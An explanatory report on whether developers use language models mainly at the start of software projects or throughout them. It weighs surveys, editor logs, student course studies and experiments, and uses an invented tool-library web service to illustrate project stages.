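# How developers use language models at the start of software projects, and what that means for technical decisions

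## Stages of a software project and how researchers measure the use of language models

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text and code, that writes both in reply to instructions. Most professional software developers now use one. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026), and 90% of respondents used a coding agent at work at least weekly. A coding agent is a tool in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself over many steps.

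Developers often report that models help most at the start of a project, when there is little or no code. Developers also choose a programming language, a database and a hosting company around then, so some researchers infer that models now influence which technologies people build on. Other researchers find that developers use models throughout a project. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different tools, divided projects into stages differently and counted different things.

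### From idea to maintenance

Suppose a neighbourhood tool library wants a small web service where members can reserve drills and ladders. The organisers and a developer begin with the requirements, which set out what the service has to do. Members should be able to log in, see which tools are available, book them and get a reminder. Nobody has chosen a technology yet, but some requirements already limit the choice. For example, if members must be able to book without a phone signal, part of the program has to run on the phone.

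In the design stage, the developer decides the architecture, meaning the main parts of the system and how they communicate. This includes whether to build one program or several, and whether the database will keep bookings in linked tables or as loose documents. The developer then builds a prototype, a quick, incomplete version for trying out the idea, such as a single page with three made-up drills and no login. Even a prototype needs a programming language and usually a framework, which is reusable code that also determines how the program is structured.

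If the organisers like the prototype, the developer sets up the scaffolding, which is the first files, folders, settings and routine code that the rest of the project builds on. The developer also makes many smaller choices at this step, picking libraries (reusable code written by others) for logging in and sending email, a tool for running tests, and often the hosting service, since settings written for one host may not suit another. Any outside code that the project needs is called a dependency. The early stage of a project covers requirements, design, prototype and scaffolding, up to the first working code.

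In the late stages that follow, the developer adds features, tests them, puts the service online and then maintains it, possibly for years, fixing bugs and updating dependencies. The developer still has technical decisions to make. In month five the library starts charging late fees and needs payment software; in year two the host raises its prices and the developer looks for another. These decisions have to fit the earlier ones, some of which are much harder to undo than others. Replacing the email package might mean changing only one file, while replacing the database means rewriting the code that reads and writes bookings, then moving the members' data without losing any. A prototype is easy to throw away, but if the developer builds on it, the service will be written in the programming language chosen for the demonstration.

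Studies seldom divide projects into these stages. Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice*, asked 481 programmers about five activities: implementing new features, writing tests, triaging bugs, restructuring code, and writing text such as documentation. All five can happen early or late in a project, so the answers do not show when in a project programmers use models.

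The term "new project" is also ambiguous. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) counted a project on the code-hosting site GitHub as new if its creation date was after 29 August 2025. They included only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits (saved sets of changes). The tool library's service would be well past its scaffolding by the time it reached that size.

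### From autocomplete to agents

The tools have also changed. GitHub's Copilot appeared in 2021. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the model it ran on as one of the first language models that developers used in practice. Copilot worked as autocomplete, proposing the next line or block of code as the developer typed. With ChatGPT, released in November 2022, developers could describe a problem in a chat window and copy code from the answer. Both kinds of tool are coding assistants, meaning that the model makes suggestions and the developer makes the changes.

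Coding agents spread in 2025. Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has access to tools. The software around the model sends it a description of the task. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as to search the files or run a command, the software carries out the request and sends the result back. It sometimes asks the developer's permission first. The loop repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished. An agent can therefore write code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. It can then submit a pull request, a proposed change for others to review.

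Autocomplete usually worked inside an existing file, in a language that somebody had already picked. An agent given an empty folder and a description of the tool library's service has to choose a language before it can write any code, unless the developer has named one. A developer who is vibe coding, which means describing the software and accepting the code with little or no reading, may never notice that the agent chose the language.

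A study's date limits what it can show, because the tools developers use have changed. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) reviewed 39 productivity studies, of which 15 examined ChatGPT and 14 examined Copilot. By mid-2026, 39% of the developers in the JetBrains survey were using Claude Code, an agent, at work, and 21% were using Copilot. Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool a study measured, because Copilot now includes an agent too.

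Much can change even when frequency of use stays steady. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same 95 developers twice. Their tools changed considerably between the two rounds, but they used them about as often.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are cheap, reach many people, and are the easiest way to ask about a whole project at once. But their results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the programming site Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. In 2026 it also changed both its question about AI and the information it uses to identify professional developers, which makes the results harder to compare with those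 from 2025.

Reported levels of use also differ between surveys. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 40% of developers were using agents daily in April 2026, while JetBrains put the figure at 68% between May and July. Growth in use may explain some of the gap, but the two organisations also asked different people different questions.

Researchers use interviews to learn why developers use AI tools or stop using them. In an interview for *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one developer who had given up on AI tools described wasting time searching for the right prompt. The researchers interviewed only five people, far too few to learn how common this reason is.

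Usage records capture what developers did, whether or not they noticed it. The same researchers analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, half of whom had taken up JetBrains' built-in assistant. Deletions rose by about 102 a month among those users and by about 8 among the rest. Yet half of the 62 people in the accompanying survey thought that AI had not changed how often they edited their own code. The contrast is only suggestive, since the survey drew on a separate group. The logs also don't show whether the "non-users", who had never used that assistant, were using ChatGPT in a browser.

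Public code repositories also record some use of language models. Agents often sign their commits, leave settings files or use recognisable branch names, whereas autocomplete left no reliable mark. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, used such marks to collect 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Such counts miss some agent use, because developers can switch the signatures off. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit with no sign of an agent added 29 lines in the newer GitHub projects, against 10 in older ones. They thought it implausible that people had begun writing so much more, and suspected undetected agent use. Repositories also usually lack the developer's original prompt, so a researcher can see that an agent added a particular database, but not whether anyone had asked for it.

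Annotated code fills part of this gap by marking who wrote each line. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions, including the prompts, and traced the committed lines to the developer or the agent. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. In another 25%, the human wrote all of it and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code or finding bugs, which a count of lines alone would miss.

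The developers in this dataset had chosen to install a logging tool. *AgentLogs* (2026) fairly objects that requiring developers to opt in limits coverage and biases the sample towards successful outcomes. Its own logs come from public GitHub pages and need no opt-in, but nearly all record Copilot's agent. A cruder method is to ask developers to estimate the proportion of agent-written code, as JetBrains did for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026).

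Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether a tool causes a difference. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 57 developers submit tasks from their own open-source projects. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, then compared the times. This design is getting harder to run. More developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones on which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed gain is probably too low. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

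Researchers can also test a model without involving developers. They ask it many times to build something like the tool library's service, without naming any technologies, and count which ones it uses. The technology a model uses when the prompt names none is its default. These tests are easy to repeat and isolate the model's own tendencies, but they don't measure how many developers leave the choice open or how many accept the result.

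*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that identical prompts can produce different outputs and that commercial models can change while their version names stay the same. It also notes that prompt formatting alone can shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. These warnings cover research with language models in general, but they are especially relevant to studies of a model's preferences, since a chance pick in a single run could easily be mistaken for a preference.

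### Use, perceived help and measured gain

Researchers may measure how often developers use a model, how helpful developers say it is, or how much time or quality it gains them. These measures can give different results. In *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026), 67% of respondents used AI coding tools often or always, while 53% rated the tools highly for accuracy and relevance in coding. Some people evidently use the tools regularly without rating them highly. The survey behind *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Innovation in Software Engineering* (2026) had 64 responses and included a question about the stages at which AI is most beneficial. The answers measure perceived help and don't include hours of use or hours saved.

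Gains are harder to measure, partly because "gain" has several meanings. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. METR attributes the difference to people taking on extra tasks because AI has made them quick to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual but hardly need it.

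Even these figures may be too high. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Similar errors could affect most of the studies in the 2025 review, since 35 of the 39 relied at least partly on developers' self-reports.

Developers can also use a model at a higher rate early in a project and still do most of their work with it later. Another invented project takes 100 hours, of which 10 are early and 90 late. The developers use a model in 80% of the early hours and 40% of the late ones, which comes to 8 early hours and 36 late ones.

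| | Hours of work | Rate of use | Hours with a model | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 80% | 8 | 18% |
| Late | 90 | 40% | 36 | 82% |
| Whole project | 100 | 44% | 44 | 100% |

In this project, the rate of use (how often developers use a model within a stage) is twice as high early on, but the share of use (how much of all model use falls in that stage) is more than four times as high later. Models are therefore "used most at the start" by rate and "used mostly later" by share. Most of the use would fall early only if the late rate dropped below 9%.

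A language model can save more time per hour of use at the start of a project but more time in total later. Suppose developers use a model for 8 hours at the start and 36 hours in the rest of the project. If each hour of use saves 30 minutes at the start and 10 minutes later, the model saves 4 hours at the start and 6 hours later.

Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 9,190 of 12,794 new GitHub projects (72%) and in 33,783 of 127,670 older ones (26%). Even so, new projects made up only about 21% of all the projects with traces, a share that depends on how many projects of each kind the researchers sampled. The 72% may be somewhat high, since a young project can reach 100 commits more easily with an agent's help. The new projects also began when agents were already common, so the gap between 72% and 26% mixes the effect of being new with the effect of starting in late 2025 or 2026.

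## The case that language models help most at the start of a project

### Why early work suits a language model

When the tool library's developer begins, there is no existing code for a model to break or duplicate. A year later, a model could break a working feature or write a second version of a function that a colleague finished last month. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers about coding agents, and one complained that an agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries".

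Early code also varies little between projects. Most web services need a login page, a form that saves to a database and some settings files. Programmers call this kind of code boilerplate, and another developer in the survey described it as code "that we wish we didn't have to write in the first place". Models can learn it from the many examples in public repositories, but nobody has published code for the tool library's rules about who may borrow the chainsaw.

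A new project often requires a language the developer doesn't know. A developer who knows Python but has to write a phone app in Swift can describe what the program should do, and a model can turn that description into Swift. In GitHub's *How developers spend the time they save thanks to AI coding tools*, the developer Chrissy LeMaire recalls that AI made switching from PowerShell and SQL to JavaScript "much less stressful". GitHub sells such a tool and presumably picked a satisfied user, but the benefit is plausible. It should shrink as the developer learns the language.

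Mistakes also do less harm at the start. If a prototype lets two people book the same drill, it inconveniences no one, because the drill is made up. The developer can try three designs with a model's help and throw two away.

Some of the help is in getting started and has little to do with code quality. LeMaire used to spend a while on setup before reaching "the exciting parts" of a project, and now leaves it to a model. An engineer quoted in *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?*, an older survey by the programming newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, liked that AI "breaks the initial barrier" of not knowing where to begin.

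If these reasons are right, a model should become less useful as a project goes on, because the codebase grows, the remaining work becomes more specific, the developer gets more fluent and errors begin to affect real users. To check this, researchers have to follow the same projects from beginning to end.

### The Singapore course project

*An Empirical Study on Usage and Perceptions of LLMs* (Rasnayaka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how 214 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore used and viewed language models. In 2023 the students worked in 37 teams of up to six, building a static program analyser in C++ over a 13-week semester. The analyser examines another program's code without running it and answers questions about it, such as which variables a given line uses. The project took each student about 20 hours a week, so it was far bigger than an ordinary programming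 exercise.

The instructors encouraged students to use language models but did not require it. Students had to mark where each AI-generated snippet in the project began and ended. They also recorded which tool had produced it and whether they had changed none of its lines, up to a tenth of them, or more. The researchers extracted the marked code from the teams' submissions at three milestones: after the second and fourth of five two-week sprints, and at the end of the project.

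| Milestone | New AI snippets | Share of snippets | New AI lines | Share of lines | Lines per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 84% | 1,781 | 73% | 34 |
| Second | 3 | 5% | 159 | 6% | 53 |
| Third | 7 | 11% | 513 | 21% | 73 |
| Whole project | 63 | 100% | 2,453 | 100% | 39 |

Use dropped steeply after the first milestone, even allowing for the length of the first period. Two of the five sprints fell before that milestone, so steady use would have put roughly 40% of the snippets there instead of 84%. The share of lines fell less because the later snippets were longer. Rasnayaka and colleagues suggest that students had learned to write better prompts, but there were only ten later snippets, so one or two long ones could account for much of the increase in length.

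The students also handed in 61 of their prompts. In 24 (39%), they asked for a solution to a common problem, such as a depth-first search, a method for exploring a network of linked items. Another 14 (23%) were about simple tasks or help with C++, and 11 (18%) were about data structures for a particular need. In five (8%), students asked the model to improve their own code. The remaining seven (11%) included requests to write tests and explain error messages.

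More than 60% of the prompts were requests for standard algorithms or basic help with C++, which fits the argument about common code and unfamiliar languages. However, students could choose whether to submit their prompts. The researchers also did not break the prompts down by milestone, so we can't tell whether requests for C++ help became less common as the students learned the language.

Rasnayaka and colleagues think models helped the teams start quickly, when the students had the most to learn, then became less useful as the students grew familiar with the language and the codebase became more complex.

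The researchers also tested the teams' finished programs for correctness, benchmarked their performance and ran standard checks of code quality. They found no statistically significant difference between teams that had used AI-generated code and teams that hadn't, which they attribute to the students' careful checking. This is weak evidence that AI code does no harm, because 37 teams are probably too few to show a modest difference and the teams chose for themselves whether to use a model. Students who rated their own coding skills higher also reported slightly more use of AI, so the teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with.

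### How much the student projects can show

Only 15 of the 37 teams reported any AI-generated code. Seven of those teams accounted for 75% of the snippets in the final submissions (about 47) and 85% of the lines, so the pattern in the table largely reflects how seven groups of students worked.

The percentages also show how the teams' AI use was spread over the project, not what proportion of their code came from AI at each stage. Rasnayaka and colleagues do not report how much code the teams wrote in total before each milestone. If the teams had written 73% of all their code by the first milestone, AI would have supplied the same proportion of the code before and after it. It seems unlikely that they had written that much with so much of the project remaining, but a team that built most of its program early could come close.

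Incomplete records might explain some of the decline. The researchers acknowledge that not every student marked AI-generated code. If students marked it carefully in the first weeks and stopped as deadlines piled up, the recorded numbers would fall even if they used models as much as before.

The marks also don't capture help that leaves no code behind. Some students told the researchers that they used AI to debug and to understand errors, and a team is likely to do more of this once it has a large program to fix. Such uses are common among professionals. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of 412 JetBrains employees. In 89% of their evaluations of an agent, technical staff reported giving it non-coding tasks that week, such as research or planning.

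The tools may also explain some of the drop. ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time, produced 82.5% of the snippets. It could not open the students' files, so students had to paste in whatever code it needed. That was easy in the second week, when there were only a few files, and much harder in the twelfth. This limitation has since eased because today's agents search the files themselves, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the students' growing skill.

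The same research group later ran a similar study with better tools. Agrawal, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project*, followed 126 students in 21 teams who built the same kind of program. The university paid for ChatGPT and Copilot, and the instructors encouraged students to use them. The submissions contained 535 marked snippets at the first milestone, 699 at the second and 730 at the third, so the first count was already 73% of the final one.

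AI use was again uneven across teams. Five reported no AI-generated code, while two accounted for 58% of the final snippets. The early peak remains without those two teams, as the proportion of snippets in place by the first milestone then rises to 85%.

These are running totals, so they don't show when a late snippet replaced an early one, and they still depend on what students chose to report. The ChatGPT code in the projects also grew closer to the model's original output as the semester went on, so students may have been finding each snippet more useful while adding fewer of them. The second study makes a chance result less likely, but it covered the same kind of course at the same university and used the same counting method.

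These 21 teams wrote 582,117 lines of code, an average of nearly 28,000 per team, and 6.95% of those lines were AI-generated. If the 37 earlier teams wrote about as much per team, their 2,453 marked lines were only about 0.2% of their code, and the evidence that models helped most at the start rests on that small fraction.

Tanay, Arinze and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine students at Purdue University in the middle and at the end of a semester for *An Exploratory Study on Upper-Level Computing Students' Use of Large Language Models*. The students' course project was well suited to comparing work on new code with work on existing code, because teams spent four weeks writing a program from scratch, then swapped programs and spent twelve weeks extending another team's work. The course required them to use language models and to write most of the code in TypeScript, which it had not taught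 them.

The interviewers asked whether students had used models differently in the two phases, but the published results give counts only by kind of use. All nine students used models for programming, five for generating ideas and three for managing the project. Some of the examples come from the start. One student used ChatGPT for "getting started with TypeScript", and another asked it at the beginning of the semester to propose a timeline and divide the work among four people. A third used it to get a broad picture of the project, but handled the details himself when he had to make the parts work together.

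Six of the nine students interviewed thought that people need some background knowledge to get much out of a model, which also complicates the argument about unfamiliar languages. A beginner in TypeScript has the most to gain from generated TypeScript but is the least able to spot what is wrong with it.

Neither course can show that models influence the main technical decisions in a project. In Singapore, the instructors had chosen C++ and laid out the main parts of the program, for reading the code, storing information about it and answering questions, before the students began. The students asked models about smaller choices within that plan, such as how to store a set of linked items.

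Even so, researchers have treated the Singapore result as a finding about software projects in general. Rasnayaka and colleagues conclude that models are "significantly beneficial in the early stages of software development projects". In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) cite them twice for the claim that models are particularly helpful early on, and use this claim to justify testing which technologies models pick for new projects. They don't mention in either place that the evidence came from coursework in which the instructors had picked the language.

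### What professional developers report

Surveys of professionals better support the general claim, although they mostly record how useful respondents find the models. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys from 2023 to 2025. Higher productivity was the benefit respondents perceived most, and rapid prototyping and learning also stood out. But few of these surveys were designed to compare project stages. Most covered tasks such as generating code, writing tests and debugging, and only one covered using AI to start a first draft.

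Vukovic and colleagues also surveyed 57 employees of a technology company in May 2025. Some had adopted AI for tasks that often come at the start of a project: exploring design ideas, building prototypes quickly, producing boilerplate or learning an unfamiliar language. Others wanted help understanding someone else's code, writing tests or improving code they already had.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. In October 2025, Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work in the previous year. Respondents rated how effective AI was for each task they or their teams used it for. For creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code, 62% chose "very" or "extremely" effective, compared with 42% for adding or updating features in existing code.

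That gap of 20 percentage points is some of the clearest evidence for the view, but it has two weaknesses. Sonar profits when companies worry about AI changing their existing code, and the people who rated each task were not the same. Only 48% of respondents reported using AI to create new projects in this way, compared with 76% for changing existing code. Developers willing to let a model write most of a new project probably already think well of models.

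AI got better ratings for new projects than for changes to existing code, but fewer respondents used it for new projects. Multiplying each task's adoption rate by the share of users who found AI highly effective suggests that about 30% of all respondents used it to create new projects and found it highly effective, compared with about 32% for changing existing code.

Sonar's respondents also gave high ratings to some tasks that come later in a project. Writing documentation scored 74% and explaining existing code 66%, both higher than new projects. Sonar concludes that developers see AI as a good "explainer" and "prototyper" but doubt it as a maintainer. Models may therefore be better at describing existing code than at changing it.

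The answers also fit the argument that mistakes do less harm early in a project. About 88% of respondents said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said they used it for software critical to the business.

Huang and colleagues' survey gives a more detailed breakdown. They asked developers to describe in their own words the work they would and would not give to an agent, then counted how many considered each task suitable or unsuitable.

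| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate or scaffolding | 25 | 0 |
| Prototypes or small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Starting or setting up a new project | 10 | 4 |
| High-level plans, such as the architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Choosing technologies | 1 | 4 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Integrating with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |

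Developers in this survey rated agents highly for prototypes and boilerplate and poorly for existing code, as we would expect if language models helped most at the start of a project. But they rated agents as highly for documentation and tests as for boilerplate, and developers write documentation and tests throughout a project. Planning the architecture and choosing technologies belong to the start, yet more developers considered agents unsuitable for these tasks than suitable. In this survey, whether a task is routine seems to matter more than when it comes up.

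The researchers deliberately looked for AI enthusiasts by contacting people active in AI-related projects on GitHub. The positive counts are therefore probably higher than they would be among developers in general, which makes the negative counts more striking. Since the answers were open-ended, a low count may just mean that few people thought to mention a task. The survey ended in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

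Evidence about the very beginning of a project is less favourable. In *Learning to Code with Context* (2025), 33 of 38 students used AI while coding and testing, but only 13 did while analysing what the program had to do. Early adopters interviewed for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) found models effective for coming up with ideas and for testing and debugging, which mostly come later, but less useful for generating requirements. The case for early use is therefore stronger for the prototype and scaffolding than for the requirements that precede them.

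Existing code can also help a model. One developer whom Huang and colleagues interviewed used agents to move a project to React, a popular framework for web pages. The move took three days instead of the two weeks he would have expected, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. The researchers suspect it went well because React is so common and the old code gave the agents a structure to follow. This case fits the argument that models help more when the code is of a common kind, but not the argument that they help more when there is no existing code.

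The claim that early mistakes do little harm depends on whether the team keeps the prototype. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team built two systems by prompting a language model, one for sharing knowledge within organisations and one for searching academic documents. The model sped up the scaffolding, and the team soon had working prototypes. But the team meant to keep both systems, and some of the early code had serious faults.

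In the first system, the generated database queries left out the check that keeps each project's data separate. If libraries in several towns shared the tool library's service, the same mistake could let members in one town see bookings in another. The early versions also handled slow jobs, such as processing uploaded documents, while the user waited. This soon made them unstable under repeated use, so the team had to move those jobs into the background.

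Shuvo and colleagues found that generated code usually lacked such safeguards unless developers explicitly asked for them. The team spent less time writing boilerplate and more time designing the architecture and checking that the code followed it. Their experience covers only two systems and has no comparison with a team working without AI, but it shows how a model can save time on a first version while leaving developers with design problems to fix before anyone can safely use that version.

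## The case that language models are used throughout a project

Developers also use models to work on existing code, including to correct a faulty first version. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the main uses of AI in development were generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Developers generate and debug code throughout a project, so these figures are not evidence that use is concentrated at the start.

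Most projects also continue long after a short initial phase. *AI in the Developer Workflow*, a report by the developer survey company SlashData, describes editing, restructuring and integrating existing systems as central to professional work. If models help at all with those tasks, developers could easily spend most of their hours with models after the first version, as in the invented 100-hour project.

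Agents have made this more plausible, because they can find the relevant code themselves. If some members of the tool library get every reminder twice, an agent can search for the files that send email and read only the relevant ones. GitHub now markets agents for work on several codebases at once. According to *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* (Constantin, 2026), its new Copilot app runs agents across repositories in parallel.

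Existing code can also guide an agent, as it seems to have done when one of Huang and colleagues' interviewees moved a project to React. When Stack Overflow asked developers which sources of context they trust, 85% chose project goals and requirements and 73% chose code and documentation. On the first day of a project, a developer can give the agent the goals but has no code yet.

### What developers say they use AI for

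The Stack Overflow (2026) survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Only 14,428 people answered its question about attitudes to AI, so the figures on tasks may also come from fewer than half of the respondents.

*What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training company Ardan Labs, lists further uses from the same survey. About 59% of respondents used AI to answer straightforward technical questions, 58% to write or improve tests and 50% to understand or get started on a new codebase. Its figures for generating code (69%) and debugging (64%) are slightly higher than Stack Overflow's own, perhaps because they cover a different group of respondents.

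The 50% is the strongest evidence among these figures that developers use AI after a project has started, because a codebase that is "new" to a developer already exists. Respondents also found AI about as useful for debugging and restructuring code (73%) as for implementation (75%). That seems to conflict with Sonar's survey, in which AI got much better ratings for new projects than for changes to existing code. But "implementation" covers both kinds of work, so the 75% could combine a higher figure for new projects with a lower one for changes to existing code.

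How often people use AI may be better evidence than the list of tasks. Among respondents who used coding assistants or agents, 73% used them daily, and 31% of daily AI users used AI for at least four hours a day. A developer who has worked on one product for years and uses AI for four hours every day must be using it on existing code. Some heavy users may have the unusual job of building one prototype after another.

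The previous year's survey (Stack Overflow, 2025) covered a fuller list of tasks, including planning. For each of 13 parts of the development workflow, respondents said whether they already used AI mostly or partly, planned to use it mostly or partly, or had no plans to use it. For project planning, 69% said they had no plans to use AI, which seems like strong evidence against early use.

The percentage is misleading, though, because it leaves out everyone who had not ruled out AI for at least one task. Of the 25,349 people who had, 69% ruled it out for planning, or about 17,500 people. Roughly 29,750 people answered the question about planning in one way or another, so the proportion with no plans to use AI for it was about 59%. The same calculation for other tasks gives these approximate results:

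| Task | Used AI | Planned to | Did not plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Writing code | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Learning new concepts or technologies | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 40% | 29% | 30% |
| Learning about a codebase | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Testing code | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 31% | 50% |
| Project planning | 16% | 25% | 59% |
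| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Developers used AI least for planning, which happens mostly at the start of a project, and for deployment and monitoring, which happen once there is something to run. They used it much more for writing and fixing code, which happens between those stages and continues afterwards. Developers in 2025 therefore seem to have chosen when to use AI more by the kind of task than by the age of the project. Huang and colleagues' respondents did much the same when they judged which tasks suited an agent.

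"Project planning" is a vague label, however. Some respondents may have taken it to mean schedules and deadlines, and others the choice of a database. A developer who asked a model which database to use could have counted that as searching for answers instead of planning. The low figure for planning therefore doesn't show that models had little influence on technical decisions.

The task figures for the two years also cover different groups of people. The 2025 figures in the table include people who did not use AI at all, while the 2026 figures seem to cover only people who did. The rise in debugging from 40% to 61% is partly a result of that difference, so it does not measure a single year's growth.

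SlashData also found that, among developers who used AI assistants, 49% used them to generate code, 44% to edit or modify existing code and 44% to find and fix bugs. Working on existing code was thus nearly as common as generating new code, and many developers must have selected more than one of these uses.

The amount of work they handed over differed slightly more. Of the developers who used AI to generate code, 46% let it do more than half of the task, as did 46% of those who used it to fix bugs. For editing existing code, the share was 40%, the lowest of any widely used task. Multiplying these percentages by the share of AI users who used it for each task suggests that about 23% of AI users left most of their code generation to AI, compared with about 18% for editing. Even among those who handed over more than half of their code generation or bug fixing, three-quarters said AI did between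 51% and 75% of it.

Developers relied on AI most for documentation, code comments and tests. SlashData thinks this is because they dislike writing them and because mistakes there are less noticeable at first. They relied on it much less for connecting a program to outside services, such as the payment company that handles the tool library's late fees. That work has to fit a system that somebody else runs and may change.

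These results support the claim that developers use models on existing code, but they also support part of the opposing case, because developers do more of that work themselves. SlashData attributes this to the models' limited context, tendency to write too much and unpredictability, and argues that larger models cannot fix the unpredictability. A survey can show that developers find models unpredictable today, but not how later models will behave.

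### Earlier surveys and interviews

Developers were using language models throughout projects before coding agents existed. In 2024, Sergeyuk and colleagues' survey of 481 programmers already covered tests, bugs and restructuring code, as well as new features. Some other early studies used more open questions, so they help show what developers did with a chatbot before agents could edit their files.

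*Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports a survey carried out between January and March 2025 of 1,963 people in the United States with a background in programming. Rethink Priorities recruited them through two websites that pay people to take part in studies. Among those who used language models at work, the five most common uses were search (72%), explanations (56%), writing (56%), coding (51%) and data analysis (45%).

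A developer may need an explanation at any point in a project, so this survey also gives little support to the idea that use peaks early. But only 53% of the sample worked in IT or computer science. Much of the writing may have been emails and reports unrelated to a software project, and some of the data analysis was probably unrelated too.

The respondents also used models lightly by today's standards. Half spent two hours or less a week with them, whereas 55% of daily AI users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey spent at least two hours a day. This comparison exaggerates the change because the second figure leaves out occasional users. Still, people who use a model for two hours a week could plausibly reserve it for particular moments, such as starting a new program, and that is less plausible for people who use one for two or more hours a day.

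*Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports a survey of 131 software professionals from 14 countries, all of whom had used language models. The researchers asked each one to describe a specific situation in which a model had helped with a programming task at work. They used ChatGPT to sort the answers into categories, then checked and corrected its work.

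The professionals described using models to generate new code, track down bugs, learn syntax and produce tests. Most changed the code the model gave them, asked it to explain things or discussed ideas with it while writing the program by hand. A minority pasted its code in directly. On a five-point scale, 88% gave models one of the top two ratings for improving their coding efficiency.

Since each person described a particular situation, the survey shows the range of uses better than it shows how common each one is. People asked for an example are likely to pick a memorable one, such as a bug that had held them up for days, and leave out the dozens of small questions they asked a model that week. The high ratings are also unsurprising, because the sample included only users.

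The interviews in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* deal more directly with the stages at which developers use language models. Between March and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 16 professional developers, 14 of whom used ChatGPT. They recruited the developers through meetup groups in the southeastern United States, LinkedIn and personal contacts. They asked separate questions about whether ChatGPT had changed how each developer gathered requirements, divided up work, wrote code, tested it and reviewed it.

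The developers found models less useful for some tasks, including reviewing code and generating requirements. Models did well on small, routine jobs such as writing unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time, but struggled with complex or novel code. Developers got the best results when they gave the model a clearly defined problem.

That last finding suggests why models might be more helpful after the beginning of a project. "This test fails when a member books two drills" is a well-defined problem whose solution a developer can easily check, unlike "What should a tool library's website do?" On this view, a project's problems suit models better as it goes on, because the requirements become clearer and there are more tests.

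Sixteen people are too few to establish this, and these had taken up language models within months of ChatGPT's release, so they were unusually keen. Their tools were also much weaker than today's. We can infer little about models that can now spend hours in a codebase from one that could not cope with complex code in 2023. But the interviewers asked about each stage separately, which most of the larger surveys did not.

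The share of code that AI writes is an indirect test of whether developers use language models throughout a project. In an open survey of web developers, reported in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, the average share of code that respondents generated with AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. If a third of a project's code dated from the early stage and AI wrote all of it, AI would still have to write about a third of the rest to reach 56% overall.

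If the early stage accounts for less of the code, or if AI wrote only part of the early code, AI must have written an even larger share of the later code. The weakness of this argument is that the 56% is an average across respondents. Some may spend all their time on new websites and generate nearly all their code, while others maintain old ones and generate very little. The survey also probably attracted developers who already liked AI, a bias its organisers acknowledge.

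### Why a task is not a stage

Two developers might both tick "generating code" and "debugging" on a survey, even if one used a model heavily for the first month of a project and rarely afterwards, while the other has used it every day for three years. Their answers don't show this difference, although the first developer's use fits the view that models help most at the start and the second's contradicts it.

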